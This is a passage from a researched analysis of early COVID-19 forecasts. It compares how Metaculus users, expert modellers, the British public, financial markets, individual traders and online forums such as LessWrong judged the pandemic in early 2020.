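The median was far too low, because countries reported about 1.8 million deaths in 2020. It implied an outbreak that would be several times worse than SARS but would still end. The high tail is more impressive. In January the crowd gave a 7% chance of more than a billion infections, which Metaculus later judged had happened. Even in late March it gave only 28.8%. Whether 7% amounts to "serious odds" is debatable, but it was published while almost all known cases were in China. The 2% or 3% chance of 100 million deaths was too gloomy. At the 0.6% fatality rate that researchers later estimated for China, that many deaths would have required about twice as many infections as there are people.

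The Metaculus crowd did well on some short-range questions. Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus will be reported* (2020) was about the count for 3 February, and a second question with the same wording was about 17 February. *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020) was about the count for 2 March. All three used the running total kept by Johns Hopkins University.

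| Count | Question opened | Final median (middle half of the forecast) | Result | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 3 February | 27 January | 17,970 (15,520–21,010) | 17,500 | 74.9 |
| World, 17 February | 28 January | 75,520 (65,810–86,690) | 71,800 | 68.1 |
| Outside China, 2 March | 7 February | 7,850 (6,380–9,450) | 9,170 | −13.9 |

The final medians overstate the crowd's accuracy, because people could keep updating until a day or so before the answer. The baseline score is a better guide because it covers the whole time a question was open. Someone who spread their probability evenly over the scale would score zero. The crowd scored far above zero on the world total, when almost all the cases were in China, but below zero on cases outside China. Most of the February forecasts for cases outside China were presumably too low, since the growth rate of mid-February would have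 led to only about 3,600 cases on 2 March. This is a single question, but the superforecasters also had trouble with the same number.

Travis W. Fisher became well known for disagreeing with other Metaculus users. Alexander wrote that he had "gone down in legend" for one tweet. Almost two years later, the forum post's author remembered him as an exception on Metaculus at a time when very few people on respectable forums were predicting anything big, which places his warning before the post, in January. Neither writer quotes his probability, so we can't tell how he would have scored. Hundreds of people were forecasting on the site, so someone was bound to be at the high end.

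A bet in the comments under the same post shows how much scores depend on the threshold chosen. One commenter estimated a 1 in 3 chance of a worldwide pandemic, a 1 in 2 chance that a given person would then catch the virus and a 9% chance that it would kill them, which multiplies to about a 1 in 67 chance of death. Another commenter bet him, eventually at ten to one, that fewer than 11.6 million people would die within a year, a tenth of the number his estimate implied. About two million people had died by the end of January 2021, according to official counts, so the first commenter lost. Yet he had treated a pandemic as a serious possibility, while the winner wrote after making the bet that a severe one was looking less and less likely.

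### The American panel of modellers

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) provides the best record of what specialists believed week by week. McAndrew and Reich invited 72 researchers who build or interpret models of infectious disease, and 41 of them answered at least one of 13 surveys between 18 February and 11 May. About 19 answered in a typical week. Only the first survey came before the cut-off for early warnings, so the surveys mostly measure how well experts could follow an epidemic that had already begun to spread abroad.

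Most weeks, the panel forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by Sunday. In the first eight surveys, each expert gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest number. McAndrew and Reich turned these into a triangular probability curve, which rises in a straight line from the smallest number to the most likely one and falls in a straight line to the largest. They averaged the curves with equal weights. If one expert expects 200 to 400 cases and another 800 to 1,200, the average covers both ranges, so the pooled forecast reflects the experts' disagreement as well as each expert's own uncertainty.

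In the first four surveys the pooled median was on average 51% too low, so the true count was typically about twice the forecast, even though the experts were forecasting less than a week ahead. In the other nine the average error was 2.5%. The 90% intervals contained the true count all 13 times. McAndrew and Reich suggest the intervals were perhaps too wide, but this is weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would achieve this about one time in four.

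Individual experts did worse than the pool. In the first five surveys, the median expert's forecast of cases scored below that of an imaginary unskilled forecaster who spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers any expert named. The pool ranked in the top half on 36 of 44 questions. McAndrew and Reich also tried giving more weight to experts who had done well earlier, but this didn't help much. The same people did not keep doing well, so a policymaker in March 2020 could not have used a few weeks of scores to pick one modeller to trust.

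The panel made its most embarrassing forecast on 16 and 17 March, when, according to the news site FiveThirtyEight, 18 experts predicted the number of American cases on 29 March. Chivers recounts that their average guess was 20,000, the actual number was 122,653, and only three experts gave a range that included it. Katy Milkman, a professor at the Wharton business school, called overconfidence "a pernicious bias, even in experts" in a tweet shared by the commentary site Hot Air (2020).

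Some forecasters then suspected that FiveThirtyEight had put the wrong date on the question, because the panel usually predicted the count for the coming Sunday, which was 22 March. A FiveThirtyEight journalist replied that the graphic was correct. The date affects the size of the error, since 20,000 would have been too low by less than a factor of two for 22 March. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) gives the panel's 80% intervals for both dates. It takes the outcomes from the survey team's database, where they are slightly higher than the official count.

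| Cases in the US by | Panel's 80% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | 7,061–24,180 | 33,404 |
| 29 March | 10,500–81,500 | 139,061 |

The panel was too low either way. (The first row is compatible with McAndrew and Reich's finding that the 90% intervals always held, because a 90% interval is wider.)

In the same survey, the panel did much better on a question that seems harder, which was how many Americans would die of COVID by the end of the year. Fewer than 100 had died at the time, but the pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The count at the end of December was 336,802. A model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

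The experts could be fairly right about deaths over the year and still quite wrong about reported cases in the following fortnight, because the two forecasts required different knowledge. The number of reported cases depended on how quickly laboratories expanded testing and how many infections they had been missing. The experts thought that tests were catching between 6% and 16% of infections, but the true share in early March may have been as low as 0.1%, according to later models. Deaths over the year depended more on how far the virus could spread and what proportion of infected people it killed, which modellers had been studying since January.

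Comparisons between the panel and amateur forecasters have had mixed results. Tom Liptay and Mike Story, two superforecasters who joined the project, were ahead after three questions, but Liptay told Chivers that there was "very little signal" in so few. He also favoured wide ranges, and on 25 March gave an 80% chance that American deaths by 13 April would fall between 3,000 and 50,000. The number was 22,108. In the first direct comparison with Metaculus, the experts were somewhat more accurate, but the Metaculus users moved ahead as more questions closed. The experts were closer on the death toll for 2020. Their median forecast in early May was 256,000, against 197,000 on Metaculus, and Recchia and colleagues give the final figure as 379,705.

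No group consistently did best in these comparisons. Because they began after the pandemic was obvious, they can't show whether outsiders saw it coming sooner than experts did.

### A British survey in April

The largest comparison of experts with the public also came too late to test early warning. Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults, nearly all between 7 and 12 April. Britain had been in lockdown for two weeks by then, so respondents already knew there was a pandemic and were estimating only its size. The experts were mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians who had responded to an appeal on social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists.

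Recchia and colleagues asked each person for four numbers, each with a range that the person thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. The table shows the median answers for three of them. The "numerate" column covers the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test. The outcomes for infections and fatality are estimates.

| UK, to the end of 2020 | Experts | Numerate public | All the public | Outcome |
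|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |

The experts were closer on every question but still expected fewer than half the eventual deaths. They were also overconfident. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain the answer to three of the four questions on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 of the answers, the numerate public's 0.7 and the public's as a whole 0.5.

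The public's guess about deaths was almost as accurate as the experts', partly because two errors cancelled out. People thought the virus was much deadlier than it was and would infect far fewer people than it did. Being good with numbers did little to prevent either mistake. The experts probably did well on the fatality rate because they knew the published estimates, as Recchia and colleagues suggest. They could not look up a similar estimate for the number of deaths by December, which also depended on what the government and the public would do over the next eight months.

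## Financial markets and individual traders

Investors who misjudge an epidemic lose money, while people on forecasting platforms risk little more than their scores. Yet the S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February, the day before the cut-off for early warnings, and then lost a third of its value in under five weeks. A few traders made enormous profits on the fall. Many people concluded that investors had missed what a careful reader of the news could have seen.

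### What a share price can reveal

A share price reflects the profits investors expect, averaged over the futures they think possible. In February 2020, that average depended on at least three guesses: how likely a pandemic was, how much it would damage companies, and how much of the damage governments and central banks would offset.

No one could tell from a stock index alone how likely investors thought a pandemic was. Suppose they expected one to cut share prices by 34%, as it eventually did. If they gave it a 10% chance, prices should have dropped by 3.4%, which good news about trade or profits could easily hide. The same drop should have occurred if investors were certain of a pandemic but expected it, after any rescue, to cut prices by only 3.4%.

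Earlier pandemics were a poor guide to how COVID would affect the stock market. *COVID-19 and financial market response in China* summarizes research by Baker and colleagues, who found that no previous outbreak, including the 1918 influenza, had affected the US stock market as much. They attribute the difference to government restrictions and voluntary distancing, which badly hurt an economy made up mostly of services. An investor who foresaw the pandemic and then checked how earlier ones had affected share prices might reasonably have kept their shares.

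The rescue by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, mattered just as much. *Spotlight* (2020), from the US securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, links the market's recovery to 23 March, when the Fed announced a large set of emergency programmes. By 18 August the S&P 500 index had passed its February record (Fortune, 2020), although the pandemic was far from over.

All this makes it hard to say what investors believed in February. On 5 February the economist Scott Sumner wrote that he suspected the stock market disagreed with the experts in McNeil's New York Times article, who thought a pandemic likely. In April he quoted himself on Econlib and admitted that he had leaned towards the market's view and kept his shares. But investors may not have disagreed. They could have believed Fauci's prediction of a pandemic and still expected another swine flu, which would have had little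 effect on profits.

### When share prices fell

Accounts give different dates for the market's peak because they use different indices. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers 30 large companies, had its record close on 12 February. The S&P 500, which covers about 500, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite peaked a week later, on 19 February, according to Market Realist's *Dow Jones Got Close to Its All-Time High Amid COVID-19*. Alexander's post on Slate Star Codex used the earlier date, but the later one is better because the S&P 500 is a better measure of the whole market.

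Investors were paying attention to the virus during this time. When China's stock exchanges reopened on 3 February after a holiday, nearly 3,000 shares fell by the maximum allowed in a day. Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Stocks Score Record Closes as S&P, Nasdaq Win Third Straight* (2020) linked the record closes in New York on 12 February to a second day of falling new cases. Those cases were almost all in China. Investors seem to have made the same mistake as many forecasters, who watched the Chinese total and paid too little attention to the small counts elsewhere.

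The S&P 500 closed at a peak of 3,386 on 19 February. On 2 March, with part of northern Italy already in lockdown, it was only about 9% lower. It lost 9.5% on 12 March alone, and a week later it was 29% below its peak, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *29 Days Later* (2020). It bottomed on 23 March, down 34%. So most of the fall came in March, when the danger was obvious to almost everyone.

### Which companies' shares fell first

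Individual companies' share prices are more informative than the index, because a virus that stays in China hurts different firms from one that closes American shops. Ramelli and Wagner (2020), in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, used these differences to work out what worried investors. They calculated how shares in the roughly 3,000 largest US companies had performed after allowing for each share's usual response to the market, leaving out financial firms for most of the analysis. They measured a company's dependence on China by how often its annual report mentioned buying or selling there.

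The table gives the results from their April 2020 working paper. Each figure is the difference in return associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on the characteristic, roughly the gap between a typical company and a clearly above-average one.

| Characteristic | 21 January–21 February | 24 February–20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with China | −1.7% | no clear effect |
| Share of revenue from abroad | −1.5% | no clear effect |
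| Debt | no clear effect | −4.1% |
| Cash | no clear effect | +3.3% |

Until late February, investors marked down companies that depended on China and on foreign trade. After the Italian outbreak, they began judging companies by whether they could survive a sudden loss of income.

Ramelli and Wagner also found that trade with China had a small negative effect on companies' share prices, about 0.4%, between 2 and 17 January, before Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was spreading from person to person. They suggest that sophisticated investors may already have been acting on the news from Wuhan. But other news about trade with China was moving the same shares. A trade agreement that the United States and China signed on 15 January should have helped exporters, which makes the drop a little more striking. Even if the virus caused the drop, these investors were pricing in trouble for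 Chinese suppliers and customers, and someone who expected a repeat of SARS would have done the same.

Company managers were no quicker, at least in public. On 22 January, United Airlines became the first US company to mention the virus on a call with investors. By 21 February about 30% of such calls mentioned it, and by the second week of March nearly all did.

### What options and volatility prices implied

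Option prices give more information than share prices about what traders expect. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price on or before a set date, so it gains value when the market falls. Comparing the prices of S&P 500 options with different fixed prices shows roughly what odds traders put on each future level of the index. Jackwerth (2020), in *What Do Index Options Teach Us About COVID-19?*, did this for several dates and found no noticeable concern about the pandemic up to 20 February, the first signs of it by 28 February, and a full reaction only on 16 March.

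On 16 March the option prices fitted a mixture of two futures for December. In one, with a weight of 42%, the index would be around 1,505, and in the other it would be around 2,966. The average of the two is about 2,350, a level that neither future made especially likely. The index alone would have hidden this split. (These weights overstate how likely traders thought a crash was, because people pay extra to insure against outcomes they fear. After a correction for this, Jackwerth's estimate of the expected level in December was 3,009.)

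The VIX is an index that uses option prices to estimate how much the S&P 500 is likely to swing over the next 30 days. Its long-run average is around 20, and on 19 February it closed near 14, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Market Underappreciated the Risk of a Pandemic*. Traders can also buy VIX futures, contracts whose value depends on the index's level on a later date. *Volatility Markets Underreacted to the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cheng, 2020) compared the price of these futures with a simple statistical forecast based only on the VIX's past behaviour. The futures normally cost more than the forecast, because buyers pay a premium for protection against turmoil, but in late February and March they cost less.

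| | VIX that day | Price of futures for 18 March | Statistical forecast for 18 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 33 | 26 | just over 30 |
| 12 March | 75 | 58 | 65 |

The futures finally settled at 70, above both forecasts. A trader who had followed a mechanical rule from 1 February, buying futures whenever they were cheaper than the forecast, would have made more than 200% by 27 March.

Cheng's result is good evidence that protection was too cheap in early March. It does not show that prices were wrong in January or at the February peak, because the futures still carried their normal premium on 21 February. Cheng also can't rule out that the low price was rational, since traders who expected governments to step in whenever markets became chaotic would have had less reason to pay for insurance. The trading rule that made 200% used no information about the virus, so a large profit in March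 is weak evidence that a trader understood epidemics.

### Bill Ackman's hedge

Bill Ackman, who runs the hedge fund firm Pershing Square, made the most famous trade of the period. He bought credit default swaps, which work like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts and gain value when investors start to fear defaults. According to his letter to investors (Pershing Square, 2020), the swaps cost $27 million and he sold them for $2.6 billion, nearly a hundred times as much. He finished selling on 23 March, the day the market reached its lowest point.

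Pershing Square Holdings' *2019 Annual Report* (2020) dates the purchases to late February, and the firm disclosed them on 3 March. The trade was therefore too late to count as an early warning. It was also a hedge. Ackman had considered selling all his shares but kept them, so most of the $2.6 billion made up for losses elsewhere.

The trade did not require much confidence in a pandemic either. A bet that costs $27 million and may pay $2.6 billion is worth making if the chance of the large payout is above about 1%. Navarro had used the same figure in his January memo to argue for a travel ban. BloombergQuint's *Coronavirus Had Ackman Consider Liquidating Portfolio* reports that the hedges amounted to about 40% of the firm's capital at their peak, so they had cost well under 1% of it. Economists call an action a costly signal if it is so expensive that it reveals what a person really believes,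 and Ackman's hedge was too cheap to reveal much about his beliefs.

Some people accused Ackman of stirring up fear in mid-March to push prices down. He denied it, according to Business Insider's *Billionaire investor Bill Ackman denies sounding the coronavirus alarm to tank markets*. He said he was already selling his hedges and buying shares that week. His other judgements were mixed. He had lost billions of dollars on the drug company Valeant a few years earlier, and in the same letter he predicted that the federal government would soon shut down the whole country for about 30 days, which it never did.

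### Wei Dai's put options

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency, traded earlier and on a much smaller scale. He described his bet in the *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning, probability and the risks of AI. Around 10 February he bought put options that would pay out if the S&P 500 was below 3,000 on 17 April. The market kept rising, which he said confused him a lot, so at one point the options had lost 40% of their value.

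Once the options had gained 700%, he argued that on 10 February traders must have put the chance of things getting this bad at less than 1 in 8. The reasoning is sound, though limited. An option up 700% is worth eight times what it cost. If traders had thought it had more than a 1 in 8 chance of reaching that value, they could have expected to profit from buying it even if it was otherwise worthless, and their buying would have raised the price. He wrote that "at least for me this puts a final nail in the coffin of EMH", the efficient-market hypothesis.

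But things with a 1 in 8 chance happen quite often. Wei Dai was unusually open about his luck. He said he hadn't known that options were historically cheap when he bought them, and hadn't foreseen the oil price war between Russia and Saudi Arabia in March or the failure of American testing. He also mentioned that he had lived in China and that his father was born in Wuhan, which may have made him pay attention sooner.

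It was harder to time the sale of these options than their purchase. The right to sell the index at 3,000 was worth about 760 points when the index bottomed, but about 200 points on 16 April, when the index was back near 2,800. Wei Dai later said that his paper profits had peaked at around fifty times his stake, and that he had lost 80% of them and kept a gain of about ten times. He had followed the epidemiology closely but underestimated how quickly the government would respond.

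He reported his gains as percentages and gave the details only after the trade had begun to make money, so his account does not count as an early warning. Other forum users credited him with earlier successes in cryptocurrency and internet domain names. That makes pure luck less likely, but nobody has published a list of all his bets, including the failures.

### Senators and other groups of investors

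Two US senators attracted suspicion for selling shares before the market fell. Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, disclosed selling shares worth between about $628,000 and $1.7 million on 13 February. Six days earlier, he had written in a co-authored article that the country was better prepared than ever for threats like the coronavirus. Kelly Loeffler and her husband began selling on 24 January, the day senators attended a private briefing on the virus. Burr said he had relied on public news reports, and Loeffler said outside advisers had made the trades without consulting her. The Justice Department investigated both and charged neither.

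If Burr was telling the truth, his sale is evidence that the news alone was enough to worry an attentive reader by mid-February. If he was using what he learned at work, the sale mainly reflects his access to that information and is weak evidence of good judgement.

Sales by two senators can't show that legislators in general saw the fall coming, because many of the hundred senators own shares and some will sell in any given month. William Belmont, Bruce Sacerdote and colleagues at Dartmouth College examined senators' trades from 2012 onwards and found that the shares they bought did slightly worse, on average, than comparable ones. This counts against any general talent for trading, though senators without one could still have profited from a single briefing.

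Jackwerth's data on larger groups of investors show that professionals were not always early. In the four weeks before 16 March, financial firms that belonged to the options clearing house were buying protection against a fall, in time to benefit, while professional customers, a group that includes hedge funds and large banks, were on balance adding to their exposure. Small investors bought protection heavily a month later, when the market was already recovering.

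### Bets made before the outbreak was known

On 22 November 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund firm, had bet more than $1 billion that stock markets around the world would fall by March. They did, and some people later wondered whether the firm had known about the virus. It can't have, because doctors in Wuhan did not encounter the disease until December. Investors had many other reasons to fear a fall, including the trade war and the length of the economic expansion.

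Bridgewater's founder, Ray Dalio, denied at the time that the firm was betting on an overall fall in the market. The rest of its portfolio supports his denial, since its main fund had lost about a fifth of its value by mid-March. These losses were among the better known of the crash, so the options alone are misleading evidence that Bridgewater foresaw it.

The blogger behind Wolf Street was similarly lucky. In *My Conversation with MarketWatch About my Hair-Raising Contrarian Short Positions Taken Out* (2020), he recalls publishing his bets against the market on 30 December 2019, the day Wuhan's hospitals received their first notices about the outbreak. If either bet had begun six weeks later, the trader who made it would probably appear on lists of people who saw the pandemic coming.

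### Whether slow prices refute the efficient-market hypothesis

The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by reading the news. Sumner wrote in April that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a longtime believer in the hypothesis, had begun to wonder by mid-March whether markets handled certain unusual events badly.

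A crash by itself does not refute the hypothesis. As one of Sumner's readers pointed out, if a serious and a mild outcome are equally likely, the price should be between the prices each would justify, and it will look wrong afterwards whichever happens. Another reader, Matthias Görgens, thought the real challenge to the hypothesis was that a group of people had beaten the market using public information. Others replied that some people expect a fall on any given day, and that at least one person who was right about this pandemic had wrongly given the same warning about the previous three.

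Suppose there is a 1% chance that a particular amateur can reliably spot such mistakes, and that anyone with this ability would certainly win a bet that other people win one time in eight. After one win, the chance that the amateur has the ability rises to about 7%. It should rise less if we heard of the amateur only because the bet paid off, which is survivorship bias. Wei Dai recognized this and told readers they would be right to discount his evidence more than he did.

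Sumner concluded that the episode should weaken belief in the hypothesis, "but only a little bit". He defended the market by noting that China was getting its epidemic under control and that the United States had only 15 known cases on 20 February. This defence is fairly persuasive for the February peak, but much less so for 2 March, when cases were climbing quickly in Europe and the futures still implied that the turmoil would soon subside.

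He also asked how an investor could use the lesson. Well-informed people sometimes forecast better than the market, but others wrongly believe they do, and he saw no way for investors to tell in advance which group they were in. He thought markets might just as easily overreact to the next outbreak.

Cheng's trading rule is one example of the repeated wins that critics demanded, though it didn't come from someone watching the virus. He tested a version that also bet against volatility when futures were expensive, using data from 2004 onward. It earned about 3.4% a month after trading costs and an adjustment for market risk, with unusually large gains in 2008 and 2020. Cheng had published the underlying pattern in 2019, so traders could have known about it before the pandemic, but they still left the futures too cheap in March.

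## Online communities and the general public

Wei Dai was one of several people around LessWrong who took the virus seriously in February 2020. Many commentators have since credited the whole rationalist community, the loose online group centred on that forum. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, argued forcefully in *On “armchair epidemiology”* on 30 March 2020 that people should have ignored the official agencies and listened to "contrarian, rationalist nerds and tech tycoons". He hadn't done so himself. On 4 February he had told a worried friend that ordinary flu was a much greater risk, and by the end of March both of her parents had COVID.

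People often cite the claim as a reason to trust the same community on other subjects, so it matters whether the claim is true of the group or only of a few members.

### Warnings posted before 20 February

The best evidence for the claim comes from a neighbouring site, the effective altruism forum. On 26 January one of its users gave the outbreak a more than 2% chance of killing over 50 million people within a year. The user argued that the virus had the features researchers had listed for a disease that could cause a global disaster: it spread during a long incubation period, it infected people easily, few people were immune, doctors had no treatment, and it killed a small but significant share of patients. The user advised readers to prepare, limit their exposure and warn people at high risk. The early Metaculus forecasts survive in the comments under the post.

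This warning was early and correct, made when WHO had counted fewer than 3,000 cases, but part of its reasoning was poor. The author fitted an exponential curve to China's case counts that grew by almost 50% a day, though much of that growth was probably testing catching up with existing infections. The author did not extend the curve to 20 February, but doing so gives about 66 million cases, while China reported under 75,000. The author also relied on the Imperial team's R0 of 2.6, which was much better evidence.

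Not all the forum's readers were as worried. In late January one of them offered to bet up to $100, at even odds, that confirmed deaths in 2020 would not exceed 10,000. Only a friend took the bet, although the post eventually drew more than a hundred comments. This is weak evidence that few readers thought a severe pandemic likely, since plenty of people don't bet with strangers, but anyone who did think so was passing up an attractive bet. By early February the man who had offered the bet thought he would probably lose.

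LessWrong itself offered less early warning. A member who later counted its posts about the virus listed six up to 20 February, including the one from the other forum. The earliest, a thread for "preppers" from 20 January, was cautious and recommended vitamins. The rest covered hand washing, lasting disability among survivors, a request for help with Metaculus forecasts, and how to read the statistics. After 27 February the site had four or five new posts a day. The member concluded that discussion had increased sharply about a week after share prices began to fall.

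Other users objected to this test. One pointed out that the market's first notable drop came on 24 February, which shortens the lag to about three days. Another argued that the number of posts measures when everyone started talking, not what a reader could have learned earlier. Even if someone had posted a perfect survival guide on 11 February, the same rush of posts would have followed as more people became worried.

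Members also said they had acted before they posted. One had treated preparation as a list of chores and had not written about it, because he had no private information and others could reach the same conclusion. Some shared houses had planned in private documents. Jacob Falkovich, a blogger in the community, wrote in late February that by the start of the month several rationalists in Silicon Valley and elsewhere had begun making preparations and cancelling large gatherings.

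These reports are plausible, but they date from after the cut-off, and "several" people could be a tiny fraction of the community. The member who had counted the posts replied that the sudden jump in posts at the end of February was hard to explain if most people had been busy preparing. He also thought that those who had understood the danger should have been louder. A private stockpile protected a household but didn't help the thousands of people who read the site.

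### "Seeing the Smoke"

The community's best-known warning is Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), which he published on his blog on 27 February and which appeared on LessWrong the next day. The essay opens with a 1960s experiment in which people sat in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Most people who were alone soon left, but almost everyone who sat with two calm companions stayed. Falkovich thought people were reacting to the virus in the same way, because they feared looking odd more than getting sick. A writer at UnHerd who shared the essay at the time recalls that the point was to give readers "social permission" to prepare.

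The essay came a week after the cut-off and two days after the CDC told Americans to expect the virus to spread. A LessWrong member later reviewed Falkovich's timing by searching the New York Times week by week. In the first week of February, the paper ran 85 articles that mentioned the virus, and the reviewer thought only two were important in retrospect: McNeil's report on a likely pandemic and one on spread without symptoms. In the five days up to the essay, it ran 108, many of them written on the assumption that a pandemic was coming. The reviewer concluded that Falkovich had been less "seeing the smoke" than "seeing the fire and choking on the smoke", meaning that the danger was already plain when the essay appeared.

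That seems right about the essay, but Falkovich acted before he wrote it. He said he sold a tenth of his shares after Yudkowsky tweeted on 17 February to ask how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. The S&P 500 peaked on 19 February, not before the tweet as the reviewer thought, so Falkovich probably sold within days of the top. However, he kept the rest of his shares and disclosed the sale only after prices had fallen.

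At the end of February, LessWrong users still disagreed in the comments on the essay about how much to worry. One was more than 90% sure that readers would be exposed to the virus within a year or two, but thought most of the harm would come from panic. Another wanted people to react less.

### Dominic Cummings and the British lockdown

In March 2021 Dominic Cummings, who had been Boris Johnson's chief adviser, thanked Falkovich on Twitter, writing that the essay and a post by Scott Alexander from 2 March had helped him and others in the prime minister's office "realize we were going terribly wrong". Falkovich and Speyer's *Monastery and Throne* reproduces the message.

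Falkovich was flattered but unsure that he deserved the credit. In *Changing British Minds* (2021) he recounts that the government's plan of 3 March acknowledged that widespread exposure might be inevitable. The Sunday Times reported that in early March Cummings leaned towards letting most of the population catch the virus over the summer, which the prime minister's office denied. By 12 March Cummings was pushing hard for a shutdown.

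The effect of two blog posts on this change is hard to isolate. The government's own modellers wrote down their estimate for an unchecked epidemic on 2 March, the day of Alexander's post. In mid-March more than 200 scientists publicly called for tougher measures. Cummings may well be right that the blogs got his attention first, but he was recalling this a year later, and other people had been giving him the same message.

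His tweet is also better evidence that these bloggers were influential than that they were early. He read them, so they had a chance to persuade him, unlike people on obscure survivalist forums. An essay from 27 February was also late by the standard he later applied when he told UK Parliament that Britain and the rest of the Western world had "completely failed to see the smoke" in January, while Taiwan had acted almost at once.

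Falkovich's later record was mixed. In *Changing British Minds* he recalls spending much of March reading about the drug hydroxychloroquine, which he came to regard as mostly a waste of time. In a December 2020 post he correctly warned of a wave from a new variant but underestimated the vaccines. Some readers made an options trade because of the post and lost all the money they put into it.

### Newspapers, health agencies and shoppers

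A critic later called the community's story a myth on the effective altruism forum, pointing out that some North American shops had sold out of face masks in January and that the New York Times had reported on 2 February that experts expected a pandemic. San Francisco declared an emergency on 25 February, and Canada's health minister advised people to stock up on food and medicine on 26 February. LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare, Falkovich's essay, appeared on the site on 28 February.

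This shows that a careful newspaper reader could have been as early as almost anyone on the forum. It is less convincing as a comparison of groups, because it matches the forum's typical posts against the most alarmed statements from everywhere else. One commenter accused the critic of choosing evidence selectively, since newspapers also published many calmer articles in February. The commenter thought the community had been slower than officials, and perhaps the general public, in Taiwan, but did not believe it had been slower than those in the West. The critic granted that any lag was a matter of days and that the evidence could not settle the question.

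Taiwan is a more demanding comparison than Western governments, and a fairer one for a group that claims unusual foresight. Western governments had to worry about causing panic, so a private person could be ahead of them without being especially perceptive. But Taiwan had experience with SARS, so a group could be slower than the Taiwanese public and still be well ahead of most Americans.

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background who was active in effective altruism, said in April 2020 that many of the effective altruists he knew had been comfortably ahead of most non-experts. But he also said that the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the movement's discussions, and that many members were far too confident in criticizing the advisers.

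The critic was right to suggest comparing LessWrong readers with similar people who had never read the site, such as computer science students at a good university. Nobody has the data for that, but opinion polls provide a cruder baseline.

### What the public told pollsters

Many Americans were already worried in January. Morning Consult's *Even as CDC Says Risk of Coronavirus Is Low in U.S* (2020) describes a survey of 2,200 adults conducted from 24 to 26 January, the same weekend as the 2% forecast. Nearly half thought it at least somewhat likely that someone in their state would become infected. In the poll's fuller results, 37% were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. Ipsos' *Majority of Canadians (87%) Aware of the Coronavirus* (2020) found that Canadians were more likely to see the virus as a threat to the world than to themselves.

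Other pollsters asked again in February, including the Angus Reid Institute in *Half of Canadians taking extra precautions as coronavirus continues to spread* and KFF in *Most Americans are Concerned That There Will Be a Major Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020). Ipsos' *Most say the Coronavirus is an on-going threat* (2020) covered eight countries.

| Poll | When | Wider worry | Personal worry |
|---|---|---|---|
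| Morning Consult, US | 24–26 January | 74% at least as concerned as about Ebola in 2014 | – |
| Ipsos, Canada | 27–28 January | 49% saw a high threat to the world, 30% to Canada | 16% saw a high threat to themselves or family |
| Angus Reid Institute, Canada | early February | 76% concerned about the global situation | 30% worried about catching it |
| Ipsos, US | 7–9 February | 55% saw a high threat to the world | – |
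| KFF, US | before 24 February | 55% concerned about a major US outbreak | 43% concerned about themselves or family |

More than a third of American adults were very concerned about the virus in late January, so it is hard to maintain that only a few clever people online, such as LessWrong readers, had noticed it.

But people can tell a pollster they are "very concerned" without acting on it, and they are concerned about many things. Morning Consult's respondents also reported surprisingly high concern about Ebola and Zika, neither of which was then spreading in the United States, though they were clearly more worried about the coronavirus. Answers also depended heavily on the wording. Daily Hive (2020) reports that in the Angus Reid survey, seven in ten Canadians called the threat "largely overblown". Since 76% were concerned about the global situation, at least about 45% must have held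 both views.

Personal worry also did not match the evidence about who was in danger. Reports from China already showed that the disease killed mainly older people, but in the Ipsos survey, 24% of the youngest Canadian adults saw a high threat to themselves or their families, compared with 11% of baby boomers.

The public was also inconsistent in how it compared the coronavirus with flu. Morning Consult found more concern about the spread of the coronavirus than about flu. In February, AP-NORC's *Few Americans Worry about Coronavirus Infection* (2020) found that more people were worried about catching flu than the coronavirus. Perhaps people saw the coronavirus as more of a danger to the country than to themselves, or perhaps a month of being told to worry about flu had influenced them.

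Being concerned is also different from expecting a pandemic or preparing for one. The Angus Reid Institute found that half of Canadians were taking extra precautions, but according to Daily Hive only 12% were avoiding public places more than they normally would. The 26 January post contained a number, reasons and advice, which is much more than a poll answer contains. The polls suggest that early worry was common, but they don't show how many people had thought the matter through.

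### Technology investors, preppers and Reddit

Some technology investors have a better dated record of warnings than LessWrong. On 30 January, Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and co-founder of a genetic testing company, asked his 130,000 Twitter followers whether the coronavirus was "the pandemic that public health people have been warning about for years". According to CoinDesk (2020), he urged San Francisco to cancel its Chinese New Year parade, which went ahead on 8 February. He gave no odds, but together the tweets amount to an early correct warning.

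Business Insider reported, based on a photograph on Twitter, that by 6 February the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had a sign on its door asking visitors not to shake hands. Morris (2020) recalled in a Fortune newsletter that from about early February some cryptocurrency enthusiasts were discussing infection rates, sharing tips on stockpiling and moving their meetings online.

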